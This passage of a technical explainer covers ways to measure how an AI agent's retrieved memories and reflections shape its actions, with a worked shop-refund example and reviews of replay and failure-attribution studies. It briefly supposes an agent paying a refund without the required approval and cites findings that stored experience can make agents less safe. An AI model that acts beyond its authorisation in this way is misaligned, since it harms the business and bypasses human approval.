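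Suppose the shop tests ten old records over 200 conversations about late parcels. The context has five memory slots. The search fills four of them, never with any of the ten, and the program fills the fifth at random, so each record gets 20 conversations. The agent gives refunds in 12 of the 20 conversations with episode 2207 and in 45 of the other 180:

$$\hat{U}_R = \frac{12}{20} - \frac{45}{180} = 0.60 - 0.25 = 0.35$$

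The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{20} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{180}} \approx 0.114$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.57. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small group of 20.

The draw doesn't depend on the customer's message, so lost-parcel cases are equally likely to fall in either group. Random assignment therefore removes the second term of Yang and colleagues' gap, except for chance differences between the groups. Subtracting the average for the group without the episode removes the first term.

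In the 180 conversations without episode 2207, the fifth slot held one of the other nine records, so the estimate compares the episode with a typical record from the pool rather than with an empty slot. If the other nine were also well-rated refunds, the estimate would be much smaller. Behnam and Wang formally define the alternative as the search's next-ranked memory, but their design fills the slot with another randomly drawn one.

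Some systems already choose content partly at random, so their ordinary logs may be enough to estimate the effects of that content. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a method for online platforms that records what the algorithm showed, something else it could have shown, and the relative probability of the two. The method can estimate an average effect even when unrecorded factors influence both users' preferences and the options. It would not work for an agent whose search always returns the highest-ranked records, because that search involves no chance.

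### How well the estimates worked

On LongMemEval, Behnam and Wang reserved two of six slots and ran each question 90 times. Each pool held about 32 memories, so every memory filled a reserved slot five or six times. Choosing each memory independently at random in each run would have left about a third of the pool with fewer than five. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

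In a comparison test, they randomly removed memories from the store and let the search fill every slot. The table shows estimates and standard errors for three required memories.

| Required memory | Search rank | Changing the store | Random slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial of Disney+ last month | 23 of 458 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.704 ± 0.329 |
| Birth of twins | 3 of 494 | 0.014 ± 0.009 | no estimate |
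| 25 hours spent on one game | 4 of 431 | 0.157 ± 0.050 | 0.156 ± 0.226 |

The Disney+ memory never reached the context in the store test, so its estimate of exactly zero, with no apparent uncertainty, is meaningless. With six random turns, its estimated benefit was large but only just over two standard errors from zero. The memory about the twins was in the context in all 90 runs with random slots, so there were no runs without it for comparison. For the gaming memory, both methods gave almost the same estimate, but the random slots were less precise because they wasted turns on memories the store test could already measure.

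Behnam and Wang summarise the results across all memories with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen required memory has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen memory that the question does not require. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Changing the store gave 0.54 and random slots gave 0.66. For memories that the search returned at least 80% of the time, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.655 and 0.658, so the gain came from measuring memories that the search returned less often rather than from a better formula. The gain is modest, since random slots would still rank the required memory lower in about a third of pairs.

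One reason may be that these questions need several memories at once. On LongMemEval, the share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the context held every required memory, then jumped to 0.73. Randomly adding one missing memory may therefore show no benefit if another is still absent, and it can even make the answer worse. One question asked how many hours a user had spent gaming in total, and a required memory mentioned 10 hours on one game. That memory's estimated effect was −0.256, because the model tended to report the partial figure as the total. AUC is therefore an imperfect test of the estimates, since a memory can be required for the full answer and still do harm when it appears alone.

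### Estimates for one query and for many

LoCoMo has many questions about each conversation, so Behnam and Wang could test whether a memory's measured effect on one question holds for others. Their estimates for a single question separated the memories required for that question from the rest with an AUC of 0.78. When they pooled the estimates across questions, the AUC was 0.58.

Pooling lowers the average effect because most memories matter to very few questions. Of 109 required memories, 77 were needed for only one of about 30 questions. If such a memory improves that answer by 0.30 and does nothing for the other 29, its average effect is 0.01, which a test with a few turns per memory could not detect. Pooling may not explain the whole gap, because the pooled analysis also reserved two slots, while the single-question analysis filled all six at random.

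*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which tests memories of web pages an agent visited, likewise finds that usefulness depends on the combination of memory and task. Behnam and Wang also tried several methods of combining estimates from old questions to predict a memory's value on new ones. None of the methods a live system could use had a correlation above about 0.1 with the measured value, compared with 0.286 for the benchmark's own labels. They conclude that their estimates can't determine which memories a system should keep.

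This is a reason for the shop to define the set of conversations narrowly. The average effect of episode 2207 across late-parcel enquiries could help a developer decide whether the agent should see it in such cases. Across all enquiries, the average effect would probably be near zero, even if the episode caused most of the unwanted refunds.

### What random slots cost

Random memories replace some that the search ranked as relevant, so some live answers get worse. Across 30 LongMemEval questions, the average score fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores rose on 14 questions and fell on 10, and the negative average came from two questions on which the search had already worked well. In a shop, a random memory might displace the rule that refunds need approval, and the agent could then pay a real refund without approval. A developer can avoid this risk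 by randomising retrieval in replays with stand-in tools, though this takes more computation.

The choice of pool is a bigger obstacle. Behnam and Wang built each pool from the required memories, the 20 highest-ranked others and 10 chosen at random, so they used the benchmark's answers to decide what to test. Three practical rules for choosing a pool found almost none of the required memories. Testing the whole store is slow, because the number of runs grows with the size of the pool $\mathcal{P}$. If $k$ is the number of reserved slots and each memory needs at least $n_{\min}$ turns, then

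$$T \geq n_{\min} \times \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{k}$$

With two reserved slots, giving five turns to each of the shop's 4,000 records would take 10,000 conversations, and five turns could reveal only very large effects.

A developer who wants to explain the disputed refund can use the retrieval log to narrow the pool to the 15 records that the search returned. But the search may return episode 2207 for every message about a late parcel, in which case the developer has to leave it out at random to get a comparison. Behnam and Wang added random exclusions to their design, which made the always-retrieved memories measurable but raised the AUC only from 0.664 to 0.671. Answer quality fell only slightly on average, though it fell by 0.64 on one question.

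All of these results come from a model answering questions about stored text. The same estimator would work with "refund" or "no refund" as the outcome, but none of these experiments tested an agent that spends money or takes several steps. *MemCredit* (2026), which tests individual memories in web agents that carry out long tasks, reports that 86.9% of the measured effects were exactly zero. Some memories with a measured effect of zero may still have slightly changed the probability of an outcome.

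### The disputed refund and the average

An average effect, like the replays, can only set limits on the chance that a refund depended on the record. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) gives the general form of these limits. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the refund rates with and without the record, the probability $PC$ that a refund given with the record depended on it satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}\right) \leq PC \leq \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

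More runs would not close the gap between the limits. Data on the steps between cause and outcome can narrow it, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the improvement can be modest.

The rates from the shop's random slots, 0.60 and 0.25, give a range of 58% to 100%. The 20 replays of the disputed conversation gave 44% to 69%. The finance manager should rely on the replays because they start from the state in which the agent gave this refund, whereas the random slots cover late-parcel conversations in general.

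Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. Suppose episode 2207 raises the refund rate by 0.3 when a customer sounds upset and lowers it by 0.3 when the customer is calm, perhaps because the old case looks so much worse. If both kinds of customer are equally common, the average effect is zero. A developer who saw only that average would leave the episode in the store, and it would keep raising the refund rate for upset customers.

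## Whether agents respond to the content of recalled reflections

Suppose a developer deletes the reflection "Refund late parcels at once. Customers rate this highly," along with the heading above it, and the refund rate falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The content of the reflection may have caused the extra refunds. But a block of text headed as experience from past tasks might also make the agent more likely to act, whatever reflections it contains.

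To separate the two, the developer needs a third set of runs that keeps the heading but puts an unrelated lesson under it. If the refund rate in those runs is 0.70, the presence of some text accounts for 0.25 of the difference and the content of the lesson for only 0.05:

$$\underbrace{P(a \mid m) - P(a \mid \varnothing)}_{\text{removal: } 0.30} = \underbrace{P(a \mid m) - P(a \mid m')}_{\text{content: } 0.05} + \underbrace{P(a \mid m') - P(a \mid \varnothing)}_{\text{presence: } 0.25}$$

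Here $m$ is the reflection, $m'$ is the replacement and $\varnothing$ means no memory block. In this example, rewording the lesson would prevent few refunds, and tracing it back to its source episodes would be mostly wasted effort. The split depends on which replacement is used, though, because any replacement made of words has its own content.

### What each replacement tests

The main study of this question is *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They altered agents' episodes and reflections in several ways and measured how often the agents still succeeded.

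| Replacement | Used on | What the model reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both | The heading with nothing under it | Whether the heading is enough |
| Shuffled | Episodes | The same steps in random order | Whether the order of the steps matters |
| Corrupted | Reflections | The lesson with some words replaced by error markers | Whether the lesson has to be intact |
| Irrelevant | Both | An episode from another task, or a general remark such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" | Whether the text has to fit the task |
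| Filler | Reflections | Dots, asterisks and other symbols | Whether the text needs any meaning |

Two of these replacements are weaker tests of reflections than they seem. The appendix describes corruption as reversing causes or swapping verbs, but the printed example mostly replaces a few words with markers. One lesson still includes the advice to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous, so an agent that followed it closely could do as well as before.

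*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) suggests that plausible errors in an agent's memory may well do more damage than obvious noise. It tested an agent with a text memory of facts about its user. Altering details in that memory lowered the agent's recall across sessions from 71% to between 45% and 67%, depending on how much of the memory changed. With random text, the scores were between 61% and 76%. The test used only three histories, and the scores varied widely.

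The irrelevant replacements also differ in how much harm they can do. In the irrelevant episode printed as an example, the question is about a person's place of birth, and the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitates this episode will do badly, whereas the irrelevant reflection, a remark about art, gives it nothing to imitate. A drop in success after replacing an episode could therefore include harm from the new text as well as the loss of the old. A fairer counterpart for reflections would be a clear, relevant lesson that is wrong.

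### Strong effects for episodes, weak ones for reflections

Zhao and colleagues tested four agent systems. ExpeL gathers episodes and reflections before the test and then leaves them fixed. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works, and G-Memory serves a team of agents. ReasoningBank supplies only reflections. The nine environments covered household tasks, websites, mathematics and factual questions. The abstract gives the number of models as 13 and the set-up section gives it as 10, but that section names 13.

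Replacing or removing episodes usually lowered success substantially, while altering reflections changed it little. One of the clearest contrasts comes from G-Memory on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, with the model Qwen3-235B:

| What changed | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 105 |
| The agents' own episodes emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Curated reference episodes replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
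| Reflections replaced with filler | 77.6% | 104 |

Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the loss from irrelevant episodes is about 20 to 42 percentage points. For filler reflections, the interval runs from a gain of about 9 points to a loss of about 11. So the episodes clearly mattered, but this comparison does not rule out a moderate effect of the reflections.

The newer models gave similar results. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the episodes lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 factual questions from HotpotQA, where it scored 53% with the original reflections and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

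Zhao and colleagues also ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models completed more tasks, but all six depended more on episodes than on reflections. In ExpeL, each model writes its own reflections, so the larger models should have had better ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that poorly written reflections can't fully explain why the models depended on them less. This is reasonable, but a direct test would give every model the same reflections.

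ReasoningBank is the most useful case for separating the effect of having reflections in the context from the effect of what they say, because it has no episodes that could outweigh the reflections. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed it to distil general reasoning strategies from an agent's past work. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, each stored strategy has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice, and three strategies go into the context.

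Google Research's summary of the *ReasoningBank* project reports that, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system outperformed agents without memory by 8.3% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Zhao and colleagues used the same model and found that removing the reflections lowered success in all four parts of WebArena they tested. However, replacing the reflections with corrupted, irrelevant or filler text made little difference or slightly improved the results. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern.

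The largest of the four parts has 187 tasks, so chance could produce a difference of about 10 points between two conditions, which is more than the reported benefit of memory. The consistency of the pattern is better evidence than any single score. If the lessons produced the benefit, replacing them with symbols should have lowered success about as reliably as removing them did. The paper reports both a temperature of 0.7 and greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token. These settings are incompatible, so it isn't clear how much the agent's behaviour varied between runs.

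### Why agents might ignore reflections

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes, each with its own test.

**Reflections may be too vague to guide an action.** To examine this, Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which an agent succeeded without reflections but failed with them. They attributed the failures to distraction from the goal, reliance on patterns that didn't fit the current page, and hasty conclusions. These cases show how reflections can mislead an agent, but they are poor evidence that agents ignore reflections, because the agent did worse with them in each case.

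In one case, a customer asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. With reflections, the agent cites one against opening an order's details when the total is already visible. It leaves the details closed and reports $2,126.32 for an order dated October 2022. Without reflections, it opens the details of a different order and reports $365.42. The evaluation marks the first answer as a failure and the second as a success. But the first answer may have been right, because another example in the same appendix shows that the $365.42 order was dated May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. Whichever answer is correct, the agent cited a reflection and followed it, although a single pair of runs can't rule out chance.

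*What Is This Memory Useful For?* offers a better test of whether shortened memories lack useful content. In 135 pairings of a task with a relevant memory, the full record scored 0.26 higher on the study's usefulness scale than an extract of matched length. Extracts and summaries did not clearly differ. Another shortened version, which kept only the end of each record, changed the score by +0.31 when it still contained the content the task needed and by −0.01 when it didn't. The agents could therefore use a short text if it held the right details, which supports the idea that condensing a memory often removes what makes it useful.

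**Models may favour nearby text.** Zhao and colleagues divided the context into instructions, reflections, episodes and the steps of the current task. They then used gradients to estimate how much each part $S$ contributed to the model's output:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the recorded output becomes more probable. The score is the average size of the gradient over the tokens in that part of the context. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, reflections scored low in all layers, episodes scored moderately, and the current steps scored highest in the later layers. Other Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

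This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The formula approximates integrated gradients with less computation, and Zhao and colleagues applied it only to the context just before the agent's final action. A reflection that shaped the plan at the start could score low by then, because its influence would have passed into the current steps. Emptying the reflection also raised the score of its slot in the early layers, which makes the score a doubtful measure of how much the model uses the lesson.

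**The model may not need memory for the task.** This test used two sets of 100 questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, in which each question requires several facts. The table shows how many questions ExpeL answered correctly.

| What changed | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Episodes emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
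| Episodes shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Episodes irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Reflections emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Reflections corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Reflections irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Reflections filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Neither kind of memory had a consistent effect on scores, which rose or fell by amounts that chance could explain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on knowledge from training. That may be true of the questions they get right, but the smaller model missed 63 of the 100 MuSiQue questions with its memory intact, so it could not already solve most of them. Memories of other questions may not help when the model lacks the facts it needs. The table also has no row with both kinds of memory removed, so one kind could have made up for changes to the other.

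### Changed actions behind unchanged success

Zhao and colleagues mainly measure whether tasks succeed, whereas tracing concerns the agent's actions. In the G-Memory comparison, 105 tasks succeeded with the original reflections and 104 with filler. These could be almost the same tasks. But filler could also have turned 15 successes into failures and 14 failures into successes, in which case the reflections affected the outcome of at least 29 tasks. Even when a task succeeds in both conditions, the agent's actions can differ. In the refund case, either a refund or an accurate delivery date would satisfy the customer, so a test that counted satisfied customers might miss the effect of a reflection that costs the shop €40 each time.

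*Experience Rot* (2026) measured both whether agents repeated a recalled step and whether they succeeded. Its agents did a task after reading the history of an earlier one, recorded before their tool changed. When that history included a step that checked the saved result, 84% of the agents made the same check. When a similar history left the step out, 17% did. Success rates differed by much less, at 88% and 58%. The histories were episodes rather than reflections, but the results show that success rates can understate a memory's effect on a particular action.

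Later evidence suggests that a specific reflection can affect an agent's actions just as strongly. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that worked on GitLab, a site for sharing code. An early version stored the lesson that it should answer "N/A" if no project had more than 100 stars. In three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. After the program that writes lessons was changed, the new lesson was to open the agent's list of projects, sort them by stars and check the numbers. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each task.

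Zhao and colleagues did not test a clear and relevant reflection that is wrong, but the first lesson comes close to such a test. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two sets of runs used different versions of the system. But 24 failures followed by 24 successes are unlikely to be chance, and the agent gave the answer that the bad lesson recommended.

*Honest Lying* (2026) reports a similar harm in Reflexion, a system in which an agent writes reflections on its failures before trying again. Across 16 environments, none of the agents' 121 reflections named the correct target object. Two environments took seven or eight trials with the reflections and only one without them. Because this comparison removes the reflections altogether, it can't show whether the agent followed the wrong lessons or was distracted by the extra text.

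A test that only counts completed tasks can also miss broader changes in behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience gathered entirely from harmless tasks could make agents less safe in high-risk ones. They attribute this to stored experience being geared towards carrying out tasks.

### Later tests and more responsive agents

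A test in *VibeMemBench* (2026) provides evidence that the content of past experience, rather than the mere presence of text, improved agents' performance on 111 coding tasks. The test replaced useful experience with a few sentences about dumplings, sunny weather and a cat on a sofa. With this passage, all three models had success rates 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory, though these differences could be chance. The passage was not matched in length to the experience it replaced.

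*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about a houseplant in the same way and measured which news outlets agents cited. Across six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of five measures. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted citations to the left compared with the houseplant memory. The houseplant memory seemed to affect two individual models, but one or two such results would be unsurprising among 30 combinations of model and measure.

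Neither test used reflections like ReasoningBank's, so the results don't contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding. But they suggest that a developer should measure the effect of a reflection's presence in each system instead of assuming there is one.

Training can make agents more responsive to what they have saved. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) rewarded agents for completing long tasks during which the program periodically cleared the context. The agents could save notes in files and read them later. Blanking the saved notes lowered success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes that didn't match lowered it by 11.5. Content therefore accounts for 11.5 of the 14.1 points, and the presence of some text for the other 2.6. However, these notes are closer to working notes than to general lessons, because they came from the same task and probably held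 details that the agent could not easily recover.

In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an instruction that lets an agent decide when to request past experience as it reasons. With ReasoningBank, they tested two models on three sets of tasks, replacing the experience the agent requested with blank text. Success fell in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. This is weak evidence that the agents relied on the content, because the researchers didn't test irrelevant reflections, and getting nothing back from a request might itself disrupt an agent.

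In a separate count of requests, agents on ALFWorld mostly asked for experience at the first step, which is another reason to doubt a gradient score taken just before the last step. GPT-5.2 made almost no requests when it used ReasoningBank, so the retrieval log alone would usually rule out the stored reflections as an influence on its actions.

### Testing the refund reflection

For the reflection about late parcels, the developer can replay the recorded state with four versions of the context:

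1. the original reflection;
2. an opposite lesson of similar length, such as "Do not refund late parcels. Send the tracking link.";
3. an unrelated lesson of similar length;
4. no memory block.

The relevant outcome is whether the agent issues a refund, not whether the conversation ends well. Running each of the four versions 100 times takes 400 runs in total.

If refunds are equally common with all four versions, the reflection had no visible effect in that context, although another record might have made up for its absence. If the refund rate is equally high with the first three versions and lower with the fourth, the agent is responding to the presence of the memory block rather than to the lesson in it, so the developer should change the heading or drop the block.

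Without the opposite lesson, it is easy to miss that an agent responds to the content of its reflections. Suppose refunds are as common with the unrelated lesson as with the original, but much rarer with the opposite one. The original lesson matched what the agent would have done anyway, while the opposite lesson changed its behavior. A corrected reflection could then stop the unwanted refunds even though the faulty one didn't cause them.

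## Following a memory's influence through later steps and sessions

In the refund case, the old records were in the context when the agent decided. In a longer task, a record can leave the context well before the action it influences. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to settle a complaint about a late order. At step 2, the search returns episode 2207. At step 3, the agent writes a plan to confirm the delay, check the amount and give a refund. A later search replaces episode 2207 and the other recalled records, so when the agent refunds €40 at step 20, a log of the final search doesn't list that episode.

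The episode could still be the reason for the refund, because it can reach step 20 in several ways:

- The plan stays in the context and names a refund as the last step.
- With a refund in mind, the agent checks whether the order qualifies for one. The tool's answer, "eligible", stays in the context too.
- Halfway through, the agent saves a note that the customer is owed €40, and a search returns the note at step 18.
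- The agent marks the order "refund pending", so every later lookup shows that status.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* includes the first three routes in its equations for an agent. Recalled text feeds the reasoning, the reasoning feeds a plan that can cover several steps, and each action and its result go into memory. The fourth route runs through the outside world and can carry a lot of influence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when it started from the code that earlier attempts had left behind.

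### Direct and total effects

Now suppose the program keeps episode 2207 in the context for all 20 steps. A developer can remove it in two ways. They could remove the episode just before step 20, keep everything the agent wrote and saw in steps 3 to 19, and let the agent choose its last action again. Or they could remove the episode at step 2 and rerun the agent from there.

| | Refund rate with episode 2207 | Refund rate without it | Difference |
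|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded middle steps kept | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Agent runs afresh from step 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The first difference is the direct effect and the second is the total effect. If $z$ stands for the recorded middle steps and $z'$ for any middle steps the agent might produce, then

$$\text{direct} = P(a \mid m, z) - P(a \mid \varnothing, z)$$

$$\text{total} = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid m)\,P(a \mid m, z') - \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid \varnothing)\,P(a \mid \varnothing, z')$$

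The direct effect measures how much the episode's text still mattered at step 20, given the plan and everything else in the context. It is small here because the plan already calls for a refund. If the episode had left the context before step 20, the direct effect would be exactly zero, while the total effect could still be 0.60.

The total effect shows whether the refund would have been less likely if the agent had never recalled the episode. Both the finance manager and a developer deciding whether to correct the record want to know this. By the limits given earlier for a single refund, between 67% and 78% of the refunds in the second row depended on the episode. A developer who had run only the first test would probably have concluded that the episode wasn't responsible.

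The 0.58 left after subtracting 0.02 from 0.60 is the influence that went through the middle steps only if the direct effect would be about as small whatever those steps contained. But if the plan had been to send a tracking link, the old rating might have mattered much more at step 20.

Keeping the middle steps can also produce a context that would never occur. A plan that says "refund, as in the earlier case" makes little sense once the earlier case is removed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a similar problem for agents that have changed the outside world. If a developer corrects an error in the history but leaves its consequences in place, the history won't match the world the agent is acting in. To measure the total effect, they say, the developer has to either rerun the agent from before the event or change the history and the world together.

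### What a replay has to restore

The direct effect takes one new decision, but the total effect needs a working copy of everything the agent deals with over 19 steps.

| What to restore | In the refund case | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release that wrote the plan | Another release may plan differently |
| Sampling state | Temperature, seed and position in the sequence of random numbers | The rerun differs from the original by chance |
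| Store contents | The records as they stood at step 2 | The search may return the record of this very refund |
| Tool results | The carrier's answer on that day | The parcel has since arrived, so there is no delay |
| Outside world | An unpaid refund and a customer who has heard nothing yet | The payment tool rejects a second refund |

When saving a run's state, it is easy to forget its position in the sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one into a program started with the original seed. The restored data was identical to the saved data, but the restored run still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states with a failure rate of 5%, and in 20 with a rate of 20%. The saved data didn't include the original run's position in the random sequence. Once they restored that position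 as well, all 24 runs matched.

The unedited reruns have to be compared with the original run, because comparing restored copies with each other would not have exposed the fault. Five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. The final outcome isn't a good enough check either, since it was the same in every condition. The program that chose the actions retried each failed tool until it worked. It was a fixed script rather than a language model, so the test doesn't show how far such differences would change an agent's decisions.

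Exact repetition may be impossible with a commercial model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed, none of four comparable responses matched the original, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four is a small sample, but a developer who gets the same result has to rely on refund rates over many runs instead. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the quality of a reconstructed context as a separate question from the cause of a failure.

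### When a rerun leaves the recorded path

Even a perfectly restored run soon diverges from the original. If the agent repeats its recorded action with probability 0.95 at each step, only 40% of reruns match the record for all 18 steps from 3 to 20, even with every memory in place. Removing episode 2207 makes early divergence more likely. Once a rerun diverges, each later step has a different context, which leads to different searches and tool calls.

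Recorded tool results then stop being useful. The log shows whether the order qualifies for a refund, but without the episode the agent may ask where the parcel is, which the log doesn't show. Even an identical request may need a new answer. For instance, the order may no longer qualify if the rerun has already issued a voucher.

The developer therefore needs tools that compute fresh answers from a copy of the shop's data. Irreversible actions must also run on the copy, because 100 reruns on the live system could pay the customer 90 times. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online retailer, with orders, refunds, stock and outgoing email. Its tools always give the same answer to the same request in the same state, so the program can return to any moment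 by repeating the recorded actions. Before changing anything, the program checks that every result matches the record byte for byte.

A conversation also needs a simulated customer, because someone told that the parcel will arrive tomorrow will reply differently from someone told about a refund. A language model can play the customer, but the measured effect then depends partly on how realistic its replies are.

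### What a full replay costs

To test $k$ memories with $r$ repeats of a task that has $T$ steps, a developer needs one set of runs for each removal and one with nothing removed. At one model call per step, that comes to at most

$$(k + 1) \times r \times T$$

calls. For 15 records, 100 repeats and 20 steps, it is 32,000, compared with 1,600 for a single decision. Starting from the step where the search returned a record saves the calls before that step. But records that arrived at different steps then need separate sets of unedited runs, since each set has to start from the same point as the removal it is compared with.

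The amount of text read grows faster than the number of calls because each step adds to the context that the next one reads. If a step adds 500 tokens, one run of 20 steps reads 105,000 tokens and all 1,600 runs read 168 million. A 40-step run would read nearly four times as many tokens as a 20-step run. Reusing stored calculations would save some computation, but these totals help explain why MemTrace considers full replay too computationally demanding. The easy first test suggested earlier, removing all the recalled records together, would take 4,000 calls.

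### Studies that look for the faulty step

Most researchers who have rerun agents from the middle of a long task were looking for faulty steps rather than influential memories. Step 2 of the refund task has no fault, because the search worked as designed and episode 2207 is a true record. A perfect method for finding faults would therefore skip step 2 and probably flag the plan at step 3.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of fault-finding, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Nobody reran the systems with those mistakes corrected to check the labels, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. At best, language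 models named the responsible agent correctly in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%.

Those labels may explain part of the low score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

DoVer tests guesses about which step made a run fail. It divides the failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, and a language model suggests a faulty step in each part. DoVer then restores the state at that step, edits the plan or an instruction, and lets the agents continue, three times for each edit. It can't use the published Who&When logs because they contain only messages, so Ma and colleagues produced new runs with saved states.

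The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set of general questions and 49.0% on mathematics problems. On the first two groups of tasks, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failure, so the agents may have achieved some of the successes on a second attempt even without the edit.

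*AgenTracer* (2025) uses reruns to create training examples for a small model that finds faulty steps. Shah describes the method as replacing an action with a known correct one and running the task again. The trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on the Who&When benchmark. In one case, it traced a failure to step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence appeared only at step 11. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report an objection from a later project, Who&When Pro, that regenerating a whole run can also change the steps before the fault. Who&When Pro instead repeats the recorded steps exactly and then inserts one error, a method that has produced 12,326 labelled failures.

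*ReplayRCA*, from October 2026, has the control that DoVer lacks. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. As the control, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failures that averaged 66 steps, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent rarely recovered from by itself, so the results don't apply to failures caused mostly by chance.

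They also point out that a repair can succeed even if it isn't made at the original cause. If the agent checked the refund policy at step 19, it might decide not to pay, even though episode 2207 had led it toward paying at step 2.

The step that gets the blame also depends on the definition, and none of the three definitions below points to the episode. Suppose the agent promises the customer a refund at step 12 and almost always keeps its promises. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the plan at step 3 the decisive error. Shah looks for the last step at which a new decision could still prevent the bad outcome, which is the promise at step 12. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. That step is the payment at step 20, because the agent could have broken its promise until then.

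Shah prefers the last such step because choosing again at an early step also changes all the random choices after it, so an irrelevant step can seem to matter. A memory test avoids this problem if the runs with the memory and the runs without it start from the same state. The developer could adapt ReplayRCA's design by removing episode 2207 at step 2 instead of replacing an action, with runs that keep the episode as the control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention one study closer to this, in which Xiao and colleagues repaired the question, the memory or both in a chat system and let the conversation continue.

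### Influence across sessions

A memory can also affect later tasks through the actions it leads the agent to take. Suppose the agent recalls the reflection "Refund late parcels at once" and gives a refund. A summarising model later reads the conversation record and writes a new reflection, "Customers with delays expect their money back." The old reflection was never in the summarising model's prompt, so a provenance record that lists only the prompt's contents would omit it.

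Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this route error reproduction when the new reflection repeats a mistake in the old one. To follow it, they give each reflection a parent set. For an episode $e$, let $P(e)$ be the stored reflections that were in the context during that task. A new reflection $s$, written from a set of episodes $H$, receives all of them:

$$P(s) = \bigcup_{e \in H} P(e)$$

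The set keeps a parent's identifier even after someone deletes the parent. It doesn't include grandparents, so an investigator finds them in the parents' own sets.

These family trees grow quickly. Suppose the shop's agent produces 60 reflections in each of three generations. In every conversation, the agent recalls five reflections at random from the latest generation, and the summarising model writes each new reflection from four conversations.

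| Reflection from | Parents | Ancestors in the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | None | None |
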